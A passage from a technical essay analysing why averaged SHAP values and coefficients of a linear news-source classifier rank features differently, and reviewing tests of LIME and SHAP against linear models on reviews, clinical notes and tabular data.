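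A word can push a prediction against the sign of its coefficient by at most the coefficient times the word's average value. This limit is 0.15 for "said" but only 0.01 for the rare outlet name, which is far too little to put it at the top of an explanation. If this happened in the news study, the words that changed sign should be common ones, but Bašić and colleagues don't name them.

Their surprise is still understandable. If a chart lists "said" as evidence of unreliability but doesn't show that the article uses the word less than average, readers can easily conclude that the word itself counts against the article.

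### A direct check

Anyone with the fitted model and the articles could test this explanation in a few seconds. They would multiply the mean absolute deviation of each of the 30,000 TF-IDF columns by the column's absolute coefficient, sort the columns by the product, and compare the order with SHAP's. If the study used LinearSHAP on the log-odds, with the explained articles as background, the top 50 should match completely. With a different background, they would need to measure the deviations from that background's averages.

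The check would test the study's settings, since the algebra isn't in doubt. A perfect match would mean that the SHAP values described the model's behaviour correctly and that the 32 mismatches in the top 50 arose because some words vary more than others. If the match were poor, that would suggest some other setting or a mistake in the code.

The published lists are consistent with the derivation. The features that appear only in the SHAP list are mostly common words, while those that appear only in the coefficient list include "cnsnews", "vaccine", "schiff" and "moscow". The order of the 18 shared features fits too. From the coefficient order to the SHAP order, "said" rises from seventh to second and "this" from twelfth to fifth, while "read more" falls from second to ninth and "tass" from third to sixteenth. This is only circumstantial evidence without the number of articles that contain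 each feature.

### Other possible causes

Sampling error is the least likely of the alternatives, since the study probably used LinearSHAP. Errors in estimated SHAP values do inflate averages of absolute values, because positive and negative errors can't cancel. But such noise should raise the rank of arbitrary features among the 30,000, and the SHAP list is full of common words like "in", "it" and "had".

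Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds would change the ranking somewhat. Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with two normally distributed features. When one feature's contributions to the log-odds varied five times as much as the other's, its averaged importance was 5 times as large on the log-odds scale and up to 6.4 times as large on the probability scale, which is a 28% higher ratio. When they varied twice as much, the ratio was at most 14% higher on the probability scale, and when both features had tiny effects it was the same on both scales. The order of the two features did not change in any of these comparisons.

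Using probabilities might lower the SHAP values of outlet names by more than this. An article that names its outlet probably contains other clues to it, so the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1 without the name, and the sigmoid shrinks the name's effect. SHAP partly offsets this by averaging over cases that lack some of the other clues. The compression would add to the effect of rarity, but it couldn't by itself explain the high rank of "the".

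The choice of background matters more for rare words than for common ones. For independent features, the SHAP library by default keeps a sample of only 100 background rows. A word that occurs in 1% of articles is missing from such a sample 37% of the time. Its estimated average is then zero, and its averaged importance in the example drops from 0.020 to 0.010. About 6% of the time, the sample includes three articles with the name, which raises its importance to 0.039 and ranks it above "the". These errors even out over many names, so a small background would move some outlet names up the ranking and others down, rather than lowering them all.

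An empty background, by contrast, would put every outlet name at a disadvantage, because "the" would no longer have its high average subtracted. If that average is 0.30, the word's importance becomes 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, which is 15 times that of the name. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the mean as arguably a reasonable baseline for linear models, since a feature at its average value then gets no credit.

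The study is unlikely to have used the version of SHAP that takes correlations into account, because that version needs the covariances of all pairs of features, a table of 900 million numbers for this classifier. If the study did use it, correlation between overlapping n-grams could matter. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) demonstrates in a simulation that correlated features share credit under this version. In a similar simulation, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports that a feature with a coefficient of zero received as much credit as the correlated feature that the model used. Function words typical of a particular outlet could in this way gain credit that would otherwise go to the outlet's name.

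With the ordinary version, overlapping n-grams can't cause the mismatch on their own. Training may split one clue's weight between "cnsnews" and "cnsnews com", but both rankings are computed from the same split coefficients.

Rarity is therefore the most likely main cause. It requires no unusual settings, and it predicts both patterns that Bašić and colleagues noticed, the missing names and the prominent function words.

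### What an auditor would still miss

An auditor who reads only the averaged chart will still miss the outlet names. Bašić and colleagues are right about this risk, but wrong to attribute it to SHAP itself when they write that "SHAP fails to capture the source bias."

Many people use this chart. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers. Nine had used SHAP, and all ten had used rankings by mean absolute value in their work. Some already knew that such rankings neglect rare features with a large influence. The team, which included SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, argued that the averages can hide important behaviour that a model shows only on a subset of the data. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) still ranks the features of a logistic regression by mean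 absolute LinearSHAP values over its test set.

Some analysts delete features with low averages. Bhattacharjee (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsafe in general, because SHAP evaluates a model on artificial combinations of feature values, where the model can behave differently in a way that masks its dependence on a feature. This masking can't happen in a linear model, because a feature's effect is the same for every combination. A feature's averaged importance is then zero only if its coefficient is zero or the feature never varies. But a feature with a low average can still have a decisive effect on 1% of the documents.

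The average is a defensible measure of how much a single word moves predictions across the whole collection, since an outlet name that occurs in 1% of articles can directly change the classification of few others. But it can miss source bias, which is spread across many words. If a hundred outlets are each recognisable by a different name, the model may be using names in most articles while each name ranks low.

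### Other ways to combine SHAP values

Whether the invented name or "the" ranks higher depends on the method of aggregation. The figures below assume that every article contains "the", with values from 0.10 to 0.50, an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.075.

| Method | Outlet name | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value, all articles | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Root mean square, all articles | 0.10 | 0.038 |
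| Mean absolute value, only articles with the word | 0.99 | 0.030 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Range (highest minus lowest value) | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The root mean square of the SHAP values is the square root of their average square, so it gives large values more weight. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for comparing causal networks, uses it because for a linear model it equals the absolute coefficient times the feature's standard deviation. If every feature is first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, it equals the absolute coefficient, so ranking features by SHAP or by absolute coefficient gives the same order.

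Averaging only over documents that contain the word removes the penalty for rarity. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) proposed this for LIME explanations of text classifiers. LIME's original measure ranked words by the square root of their summed absolute weights. Van der Linden and colleagues objected that words such as "the", "and" and "is" would score highly just by occurring often. In tests on neural classifiers for sentiment and document topics, they found that the original measure did not reliably represent the models' overall behaviour and that their alternatives did better.

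They also pointed out that their remedy averages away the difference when a word matters a great deal in one class of documents and little in the others where it occurs. "Cnn" could be such a word if CNN's own articles use it heavily and other outlets mention it in passing. The method also ranks the rarest words too high. A misspelling that occurs in three of 16,000 articles, with a coefficient of 4 and a TF-IDF value of 0.30, would score 1.20 and outrank the outlet name. An analyst would need to set a minimum number of documents in which a word must occur.

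Their other proposal keeps LIME's original score but lowers it for words whose importance is spread evenly over the predicted classes. In a two-class news model, this would lower the score of "the" but not that of a name found only in unreliable articles. It would also lower the score of a function word that appears in both classes but more often in one, even if the model relies on that difference. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, likewise average only over the explanations that use a feature, and they give more weight to those in which it dominates. People preferred the results to LIME's by 939 votes to 438, but they were judging pictures of handwritten digits, so the vote is weak evidence about text.

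Sorting features by their largest SHAP value takes one extra argument in the SHAP library. According to the library's documentation page *beeswarm plot*, the default order emphasises broad average impact over rare but large effects, while sorting by the maximum brings out features with a high impact on individuals. However, one odd document can then decide a feature's rank. Okeson and colleagues suggested using the range alongside the mean to find unusual cases and bugs. For a linear model, the background average cancels out of the range, so a poor background sample can't distort it. When Okeson and colleagues showed seven developers several rankings side by side, the developers became less certain that they understood the model, which was probably justified, and worried about how long the comparison would take.

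The most direct remedy for source bias is to group the outlet names, adding up their SHAP values within each article before taking the absolute value and averaging across articles. Suppose there are 50 names like the one above, each in a different 1% of articles, half with a coefficient of +10 and half with −10. The group's SHAP value is then +1.00 or −1.00 in the half of the articles that contain a name, and zero in the rest. Its averaged importance is 0.50, nearly 17 times that of "the", although each name separately ranks below "the". *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* does something similar on a small scale, adding the contributions of missing-value markers to those of the features they belong to.

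But grouping requires a list of outlet names, and an auditor would draw one up only if they already suspected the problem. For an auditor who doesn't, it seems better to start by averaging each word's SHAP values over only the documents that contain it, leaving out words below a minimum frequency.

All such methods also require a lot of computation for models more complex than these. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* describes the computation needed to run an explanation algorithm on every word of every document as prohibitive. Analysts therefore tend to explain a sample. A name that occurs in 1% of articles has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and no averaging method can recover it if it is.

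### Whether the coefficients are comparable with one another

The coefficients are themselves an imperfect "gold standard" of importance, because their size depends on the units of the features.

A coefficient is the change in log-odds when a feature rises by 1. That is a very large increase for a TF-IDF value, since a word's value would be 1 only if the document contained no other words. An increase of 1 is ten times the usual value for the invented outlet name and about three times the usual value for "the". Ranking the two words by coefficient therefore compares increases that never occur and that differ in size relative to each word's usual value.

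Multiplying every value in the outlet name's column by 10 and dividing its coefficient by 10 leaves the model's predictions and SHAP values unchanged, but the coefficient falls from 10 to 1. The IDF factor in TF-IDF is a rescaling of this kind. In scikit-learn's default version, it is about 5.6 for a word in 1% of the documents in a large collection and 1 for a word in every document. If the same classifier were rewritten to use values without that factor, the name's coefficient would rise from 10 to 56, while the coefficient for "the" would stay at 0.5.

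Regularisation complicates this further. Software usually fits logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients to avoid overfitting, and the amount by which the penalty shrinks a coefficient depends on the feature's scale and rarity. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked this out for linear regression with yes/no features. With a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients, and uncorrelated features without noise, the fitted coefficient is

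true coefficient × np(1 − p) / [np(1 − p) + λ]

where n is the number of observations and λ the strength of the penalty. With 10,000 documents and λ = 100, a feature present in half of them keeps 96% of its true coefficient, but one present in 1% keeps only 50%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting removes the difference, at the price of noisier estimates for rare features.

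The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of coefficients, can eliminate rare features. Larsson and Wallin ran a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features. When a feature with a true coefficient of 1 had the same value in 99% of the observations and was not rescaled, the lasso consistently set its coefficient to zero. They also fitted the lasso to w1a, a dataset that describes web pages by keywords, after scaling the features in two ways. Two of the five largest coefficients under one scaling were zero under the other.

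These results are for linear regression, but the same mechanism should operate in logistic regression. This suggests that the penalty shrank the outlet names' coefficients in the news classifier, while the IDF factor counteracted this by enlarging their values, so that a smaller coefficient could have the same effect. Bašić and colleagues don't report which penalty they used, so the net effect on their coefficient ranking is unknown.

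The model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by its coefficient, so the outlet names' large coefficients mean they had a strong effect per unit of TF-IDF. But coefficients depend on the units, so they can't be used alone to rank words by importance. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of the word's TF-IDF values would remove the units. By that measure, the invented outlet name still ranks above "the", but by a factor of 2.7 instead of 20.

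## Tests on single documents in reviews and clinical notes

The news study compared coefficients with SHAP values averaged over thousands of articles, and the averaging probably caused most of the mismatch. Explaining one document at a time avoids this problem. Within a document, each word has a single feature value, so coefficient × feature value is exactly what the word adds to that document's log-odds. Between 2016 and 2022, several teams tested explanations of single reviews and hospital notes against linear models, though some used references other than this product, such as the coefficients alone.

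### Recovering ten features per review

The earliest of these tests is in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a year before SHAP appeared. Ribeiro and colleagues used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. For each set, they trained classifiers on 1,600 reviews to separate positive from negative ones, then explained the predictions for the other 400. One classifier was a sparse logistic regression, in which most coefficients are zero, and the other was a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions about the words in a review. They trained both to use at most ten features for any review, so the complete list of words that affected each prediction was known.

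Ribeiro and colleagues then had four methods pick up to ten words per review and measured each method's recall, the share of the words used by the model that the method found. LIME worked from 15,000 altered copies of each review. Parzen, a gradient method, fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier and chose the words to which this approximation was most sensitive. A greedy method removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed or it had removed ten. The fourth method picked words at random.

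LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. The gradient and greedy methods had about the same recall on the logistic regression, clearly lower than LIME's. The greedy method did much worse on the decision tree, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple model uses, but the test was easy in two respects. First, recall doesn't penalize wrong words. If a review involves only four of the model's features, LIME still lists ten words, and the six extra words don't lower its score. Second, a list with the weakest word first scores as well as one with the strongest first. Chance explains little of the result, since ten random words from a review with 100 different words would have an expected recall of 10%.

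LinearSHAP would score close to 100% on the sparse logistic regression because it computes SHAP values directly from the model's coefficients. A word with a coefficient of zero has a SHAP value of exactly zero, and any other word in the review has a nonzero SHAP value unless its feature value equals the average. This kind of test is therefore informative only for methods that don't use the coefficients, such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

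Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test in which the size of the weights mattered, using a logistic regression without the ten-feature limit. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. A simulated user then judged each prediction from the explanation alone, by checking whether the explanation's small linear model changed its prediction without those features. The F1 scores below are percentages averaged over 100 runs.

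| Method | Books | DVDs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Gradient (parzen) | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| Greedy | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Random | 14.6 | 14.2 |

The greedy and random methods produce words without weights, so the simulated user judging them had to reject every prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. This cruder rule explains part of their lower scores. The comparison between LIME and the gradient method is fairer, and LIME scored higher by about ten points or more.

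### What LIME computes on a linear text model

These results left open what LIME's weights would be for a given linear model. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked this out, in a paper they first released in 2020. For a model that is linear in TF-IDF values, they found that

LIME weight of a word ≈ 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value

The constant is the same for every word, so LIME should rank a document's words exactly as coefficient × value does.

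The derivation follows LIME's sampling step by step. For a document with d different words, LIME draws a number s between 1 and d, with all numbers equally likely, and deletes s random words. It repeats this 5,000 times by default and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Each copy has the weight

exp[ −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) ]

where ν, the bandwidth, has a default of 0.25. A copy that has lost half its words counts about half as much as a nearly complete one, and a copy that has lost 90% of them counts about 2% as much.

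The formula with 1.36 depends on several simplifications:

- The bandwidth is infinite, so that all copies count equally.
- The number of copies is very large.
- No single word dominates the document's TF-IDF values, and the document has enough different words for errors of the order of 1/d to be negligible.
- LIME gives a weight to every word, without first selecting the best ten.
- The model's output is the linear sum itself, whereas LIME normally explains a probability.

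The guarantee on the number of copies is far too loose to be useful in practice. The required number grows with the ninth power of d, the number of different words, so doubling d multiplies it by 512. But the formula worked much better in a simulation than the guarantee would suggest. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a document with 29 different words, and the weights were very close to the predicted ones, even though the default bandwidth is far from infinite.

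Bandwidth can still change the sign of a word's weight. In another of their examples, the weight of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. Explaining probabilities probably harms the ranking less. The sigmoid compresses the effects of all words in a document that the model classifies with confidence, but it should not change the order of words that push towards the same class.

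On a linear model, LIME gives each word a score close to coefficient × value, which is the word's SHAP value when the background is an empty document. With an average background, SHAP first subtracts the word's average value from its value in the document, so LIME and SHAP can disagree about common words such as "the" even when both work perfectly.

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested explanation methods on a logistic model by ranking each document's words by coefficient × TF-IDF value. They argued that this ranking is unambiguous for such a model. They scored each method by the Jaccard similarity between the top words in the ranking and the top words in the explanation, averaged over documents. They compared LIME with Anchors, which looks for the shortest set of words that keeps the prediction the same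 at least 95% of the time when other words are removed at random. For each document, they compared as many top words as the Anchors explanation contained.

Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on IMDb film reviews, and LIME did better. Lopardo and Garreau point out that a minimal sufficient set need not consist of the most important words, so the low scores don't mean that Anchors malfunctioned. In a review with five strongly positive words, for example, any two of them may be enough for a positive classification.

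### Deleting a word and changing a column

LIME deletes words from the text, while LinearSHAP works on the columns of the TF-IDF table, each of which holds the values of one feature. Their explanations can differ for this reason alone.

One cause is the scaling of each row to length 1. When a word with a scaled value of x is deleted from the text, the software recomputes the row, which multiplies every remaining value by 1/√(1 − x²). Setting the word's column to zero leaves the other values unchanged. The film review contains "the" three times (scaled value 0.852, coefficient +0.2) and "superb" once (scaled value 0.524, coefficient +2). The table shows how much the log-odds fall when either word is removed.

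| Removal | "the" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Set its column to zero | 0.170 | 1.049 |
| Delete it from the text | −0.781 | 1.019 |

Deleting "the" raises the log-odds by 0.781, even though its coefficient is positive. "Superb" is then the only word left, so its value rises from 0.524 to 1 and its contribution almost doubles. "The" is therefore weak evidence for a positive verdict when measured by column, but strong evidence against one when measured by deletion.

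A two-word review is an extreme case, but rescaling can also matter in longer documents. A word might have a scaled value of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.2, so it contributes 0.02 to the log-odds. Deleting it increases the other words' scaled values by only 0.5%, but if those words together contribute 3, this adds 0.015, and the log-odds fall by 0.005 instead of 0.02. Rescaling thus matters most for weak words in documents that the model classifies with high confidence.

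The effect is larger in LIME because it deletes many words at once. When half the words of a document are deleted and all had similar values, the remaining values grow by about 41%. The constant of 1.36 comes from this growth. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate it as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, where 1.22 and 1.15 are their estimates of the average factor by which the values grow under two conditions. Without rescaling, both factors would be 1, and so would the constant. In their approximation, rescaling inflates all the weights equally, so the ranking stays the same.

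N-grams cause a second difference, which their analysis doesn't cover because it uses single words as features. When the vocabulary also includes pairs and triples, as the news classifier's does, each occurrence of a word in the middle of a text belongs to up to six n-grams: the word itself, two pairs and three triples. Deleting the word removes all of them and can create new ones. For example, deleting "very" from "not very good" leaves "not good".

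Suppose a review contains the phrase "not good" and a model has the following features. This example omits rescaling for simplicity.

| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Coefficient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +3 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| not | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| not good | −5 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

LinearSHAP with an empty background gives "good" a value of +0.6. Deleting "good" also removes the pair "not good", so the log-odds rise by 0.4 and the word seems to count against a positive verdict. Treating the two words as the features gives "good" a Shapley value of +0.1, the average of +0.6 (added first) and −0.4 (added after "not"). All three values are correct for the same model. They differ because the model is linear in its columns but not in the words of the text, where the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

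Readers need the first number to learn which columns a linear model relies on, and the second to learn how the prediction would change without a given word. A score that compares LIME's words with a model's n-gram coefficients mixes the two questions.

LIME and Anchors both delete words, but LIME removes every occurrence of a chosen word, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with a placeholder half the time. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that gave a positive verdict only if a review contained both "very" and "good", and applied it to a short review in which "very" was repeated. Anchors listed both words when "very" appeared four times, but only "good" when it appeared five times. The chance that all four copies are replaced is 1/16, or 6.3%, which is above the method's tolerance of 5%, so the explanation has to include "very". With five copies the chance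 falls to 3.1%, and "good" alone is enough. LIME's explanations don't have this problem because it removes all copies of a word together.

### Coefficients, SHAP and LIME on three sets of reviews

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, made one of the first comparisons that included SHAP on a linear text classifier. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on three tasks, using single words as features.

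| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Positive or negative review | 134.6 | 92.3% |
| SST | Positive or negative sentence | 20.0 | 80.8% |
| Deception | Genuine TripAdvisor review or fake one by a paid writer | 163.7 | 86.3% |

For each review, Lai and colleagues ranked the words by absolute coefficient, by SHAP and by LIME. They then measured the Jaccard similarity between the top k words of these rankings, with k up to 10, or up to 5 for the short sentences. They call the coefficient ranking local because it covers only words that occur in the review, but it does not depend on how often each word occurs there.

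Any two of these rankings were more similar than random lists, mostly by a sizable margin, but fell well short of full agreement. In the plots that include the SVM, similarity reaches about 0.7 for Yelp, 0.8 for SST and 0.5 for the deception reviews. A Jaccard similarity of 0.5 means that two top-ten lists share six or seven words. On Yelp, the top tens of two SVMs trained with different penalties had a similarity of 0.76, so changing the explanation method altered the list at least about as much as changing the penalty did. No pair of methods was consistently the most similar. Lai and colleagues had expected LIME to be more similar to SHAP than to the coefficients, but it wasn't. They had also expected better agreement on the first few words than on the whole top ten, but found no consistent trend.

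Lai and colleagues used LinearSHAP, which is exact, so estimation errors can't explain the mismatch between SHAP and the SVM's coefficients. Both rankings use the same coefficients, but SHAP multiplies each one by the distance of the word's value from its average. If all the words in a review were equally far from their averages, the two rankings would be identical. The experiment therefore measures how much these distances vary within a review, much as the news study measured how much they vary across a collection.

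LIME also had a problem with its input. The SVM software returned only the predicted class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME an output of 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other. Most small changes to a confidently classified review do not change that output. For example, if a review has an SVM score of +2 and its strongest word contributes 0.8, deleting that word lowers the score to 1.2 but leaves the output at 0.999. Only copies that have lost enough words to cross the boundary give LIME any information. Lai and colleagues also used 1,000 copies per review instead of LIME's default of 5,000. The SVM's raw score would have been a better input, so their figures probably understate how well LIME can do on a linear model.

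For one Yelp review of a burrito restaurant, the top ten words by coefficient are "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared", "even", "always", "can", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite". LIME's top ten also includes "even", "always", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite", but its other five words are "the", "dinner", "be", "and" and "you". The two lists have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

LIME's list contains more function words, as SHAP's did in the news study. Repetition may be part of the reason. The review uses "the" four times and "and" three times, but "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared" and "can" only once each. Repetition doesn't affect the coefficients, but it does affect a method that measures the effect of deleting all copies of a word. However, "be", "dinner" and "you" also occur only once, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The crude 0.999/0.001 output may also have added noise.

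The pattern extends beyond this review. For the SVM, the top words chosen by SHAP and LIME resembled the reviews' overall mix of parts of speech more closely than the top words by coefficient did. The prominence of ordinary words that Bašić and colleagues objected to therefore also appears in explanations of single documents, before any averaging. Averaging across documents strengthens it by also lowering the rank of rare words.

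Agreement between the methods also mostly fell as reviews got longer. Some of this drop is due to chance, since random lists overlap more when a document has fewer words to choose from. Scores from short and long documents therefore cannot be compared without correcting for this effect.

### One clinical note

In this group of studies, SHAP most closely matches a linear model's own features on a single hospital note. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained several models to predict in-hospital death from patients' admission notes. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. Their logistic regression on TF-IDF values had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the best neural model.

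For one note, they plotted the logistic regression's own top features next to those of SHAP and LIME. SHAP's list matched the model's except that it had "coumadin", a blood thinner, in place of "numbertoken", a placeholder for any number in the text. LIME's list shared only two features with the model's, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form that covers "unresponsive").

The formula for SHAP values may explain the exception, though Naylor and colleagues don't discuss this. They describe the model's own explanation as a list of its learned effects, which for logistic regression presumably means coefficient × value. Nearly every clinical note contains numbers, so "numbertoken" should have a high average. SHAP subtracts this average, which would move the feature down the list, as it does with "the" in film reviews, and the next feature would take its place.

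They don't name the version of SHAP either. They describe SHAP and LIME as methods that train a second model to explain the first, which fits KernelSHAP and not LinearSHAP. If they did use KernelSHAP, the match is more impressive, because KernelSHAP estimates the contributions from the model's outputs.

LIME's poor result does not fit the formula 1.36 × coefficient × value. Naylor and colleagues attribute the result to LIME's known lack of robustness. The version of LIME they used may also matter. They made the comparison with the interpret library, which provides a version for tables of numbers. That version changes the feature values directly and sorts them into ranges, whereas the formula applies to the version that deletes words. Mardaoui and Garreau mention that earlier analyses of the table version found settings at which the weights of relevant features cancel out.

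These results are weak evidence because they come from one note. Another note might have produced three or four exceptions, or none. Naylor and colleagues say that a second kind of readable model, the explainable boosting machine, showed a similar pattern, but they give no overlap figures for a larger sample.

They computed two quality scores on larger samples and included the logistic regression's true explanation among the explanations they scored. Infidelity, measured on 100 notes, is lower when an explanation correctly predicts how the output changes after random noise alters the input. Local Lipschitz, measured on 35 notes, is the largest change in an explanation relative to a small change in the text, so lower values mean a more stable explanation. They made 15 altered versions of each note by replacing about a tenth of its words with similar ones.

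| Explanation of the logistic regression | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.001838 | 0.41 |
| True explanation | 0.001918 | 1.84 |
| LIME | 0.001947 | 1.08 |

SHAP scores better on both measures than the true explanation, taken directly from the linear model's arithmetic, and LIME scores better than the true explanation on stability. No explanation can describe the model better than its own arithmetic, so the scores must reflect something other than how accurately an explanation describes the model. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive and recommend looking for better ways to apply the measure to text.

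A likely cause is a mismatch of units. In its standard form, infidelity multiplies the noise in each feature by that feature's score in the explanation and compares the sum with the actual change in the output. For a linear model, the coefficients pass this test perfectly. If a word has a coefficient of 2 and a value of 0.1, noise of 0.05 changes the log-odds by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The word's contribution is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and multiplying this by the noise predicts a change of only 0.01. Words that are not in the note have contributions of zero, so their predicted change is also zero. SHAP, LIME and the true contributions all fail in this way, which would explain why their infidelity scores lie within 6% of one another.

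The stability scores probably differ because of the sigmoid. On the log-odds scale, SHAP values should be exactly as stable as the true contributions, because the two differ only by a constant for each word, which cancels when one explanation is subtracted from another. But SHAP's score is 22% of the true explanation's. A ratio of this size would be expected if SHAP explained probabilities and the true explanation was in log-odds, since the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. A method can therefore look several times more stable only because its values are on a compressed scale.

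### From single documents to a global ranking

The same model and SHAP values can produce near-perfect agreement on single documents and 18 matches out of 50 on a global list. The hypothetical outlet name from the previous section would rank first in the explanation of an article that contains it, but it ranks below "the" in the average over all articles.

Good agreement on single documents is evidence against reading the news study as showing that SHAP fails to compute a linear model's contributions. But it can't show that an averaged chart will reveal a bias. It also provides no evidence about absent words, because these tests rank only the words a document contains.

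A reader can still learn something about the whole model from single explanations if the documents are well chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing them with a procedure called submodular pick. It scores each word with LIME's original global score (the square root of its summed absolute weights), then repeatedly picks the document whose explanation adds the highest total score of words not yet covered.

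The procedure gives rare words a better chance than a ranked list does. Suppose there are 10,000 articles. The outlet name appears in 100 of them with a weight of 1, and "the" appears in all of them with a weight of 0.15. Their global scores are √100 = 10 and √1,500 ≈ 39, so "the" still ranks higher. But the first article chosen will usually cover "the", which then adds nothing to later choices, while an article with the outlet name still adds 10. The name is likely to come up once the common words are covered, if the reader looks at enough articles.

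Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on people with no training in machine learning. Participants compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier described earlier. The original, which relied on accidental cues such as header words, had an accuracy of 94.0% on its own test data but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. The other, trained after many such cues had been removed, had accuracies of 88.6% and 69.0%. Each participant saw explanations of six posts, each showing six words, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. With 100 participants per condition, most chose correctly, and they did so considerably more often when submodular pick had selected the posts than when the selection was random. Because the classifiers were not linear, the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations ranked the words correctly, but it does show that explanations of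 a few single posts can be enough to expose a flaw that affects the whole model.

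## Tests against coefficient times feature value on 40 datasets

The tests on single documents covered only a few models. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using tabular data instead of text. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) covered 20 datasets, and the journal version, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), extended the comparison to 40. The researchers found that SHAP agreed closely with linear regression models but often barely agreed with logistic regression models. This is puzzling, because both kinds of model add up coefficient × value.

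### The procedure

The reference ranking orders the features of one row of data by the absolute value of coefficient × value, on the log-odds scale for classifiers. Rahnama and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression trained on the logical AND function, which is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Both coefficients are 0.422 and the intercept is 0.69. For the input (1, 0), the log-odds are

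0.69 + 0.422 × 1 + 0.422 × 0 = 1.112

which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The first feature therefore has a reference score of 0.422 and the second a score of 0, although their coefficients are equal. (The model is a poor fit to AND, since it puts all four possible inputs in class 1, but the test concerns only how it computes its output.)

Exact SHAP values can differ from these scores, depending on the background. If the background consists of the four possible inputs, each feature averages 0.5, and the SHAP values are 0.422 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.211 and 0.422 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.211, so the two features tie in absolute value. If the background is the single input (0, 0), the SHAP values are 0.422 and 0, which match the reference scores.

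The team standardised numerical features (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and turned each category into a yes/no column. For each dataset, the team explained the model's output on the test rows with KernelSHAP, the tabular version of LIME, and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with the values from other rows and averages the change in the output. KernelSHAP and LIME used 5,000 samples per row, and for classifiers all three methods explained the log-odds. The score is Spearman's correlation between the absolute explanation values and the absolute reference scores, averaged over the test rows.

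| Average rank correlation | SHAP | LIME | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2021 version | 0.396 | 0.497 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression, journal version | 0.212 | 0.258 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes, 2021 version | 0.401 | 0.552 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes, journal version | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| Linear regression, journal version | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.677 |

Each row is an average over 20 datasets. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Rahnama gives 0.7 as the pass mark in a blog post about the work. SHAP and LIME passed on all 20 linear regressions, but SHAP passed on only four of the 20 logistic regressions and LIME on five. Rahnama calls the failures surprising, and the journal version concludes that nobody should trust these explanations of classifiers in high-stakes decisions.

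The dataset closest to text is Spambase, which describes emails mostly by how often certain words occur in them. For the logistic regression trained on Spambase, SHAP scored 0.244 in the 2021 version and 0.223 in the journal version.

### Why exact SHAP values should have passed

A standardised feature has an average of zero over the training data. With those data as background, coefficient × (value − average) equals coefficient × value, so exact SHAP values should score close to 1 on logistic regression.

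The log-odds of naive Bayes are also a sum with one term per feature, but each term is a curved function of the feature's value, and its average is generally not zero even when the feature's average is zero. Exact SHAP values subtract that average and the reference does not, so a low score for naive Bayes does not necessarily indicate an error.

Rahnama and colleagues attribute the failures on both classifiers to LIME and SHAP fitting a linear model to predicted probabilities. But in their set-up the methods explained log-odds, which are linear in the features for logistic regression.

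### Sampling error and the feature filter

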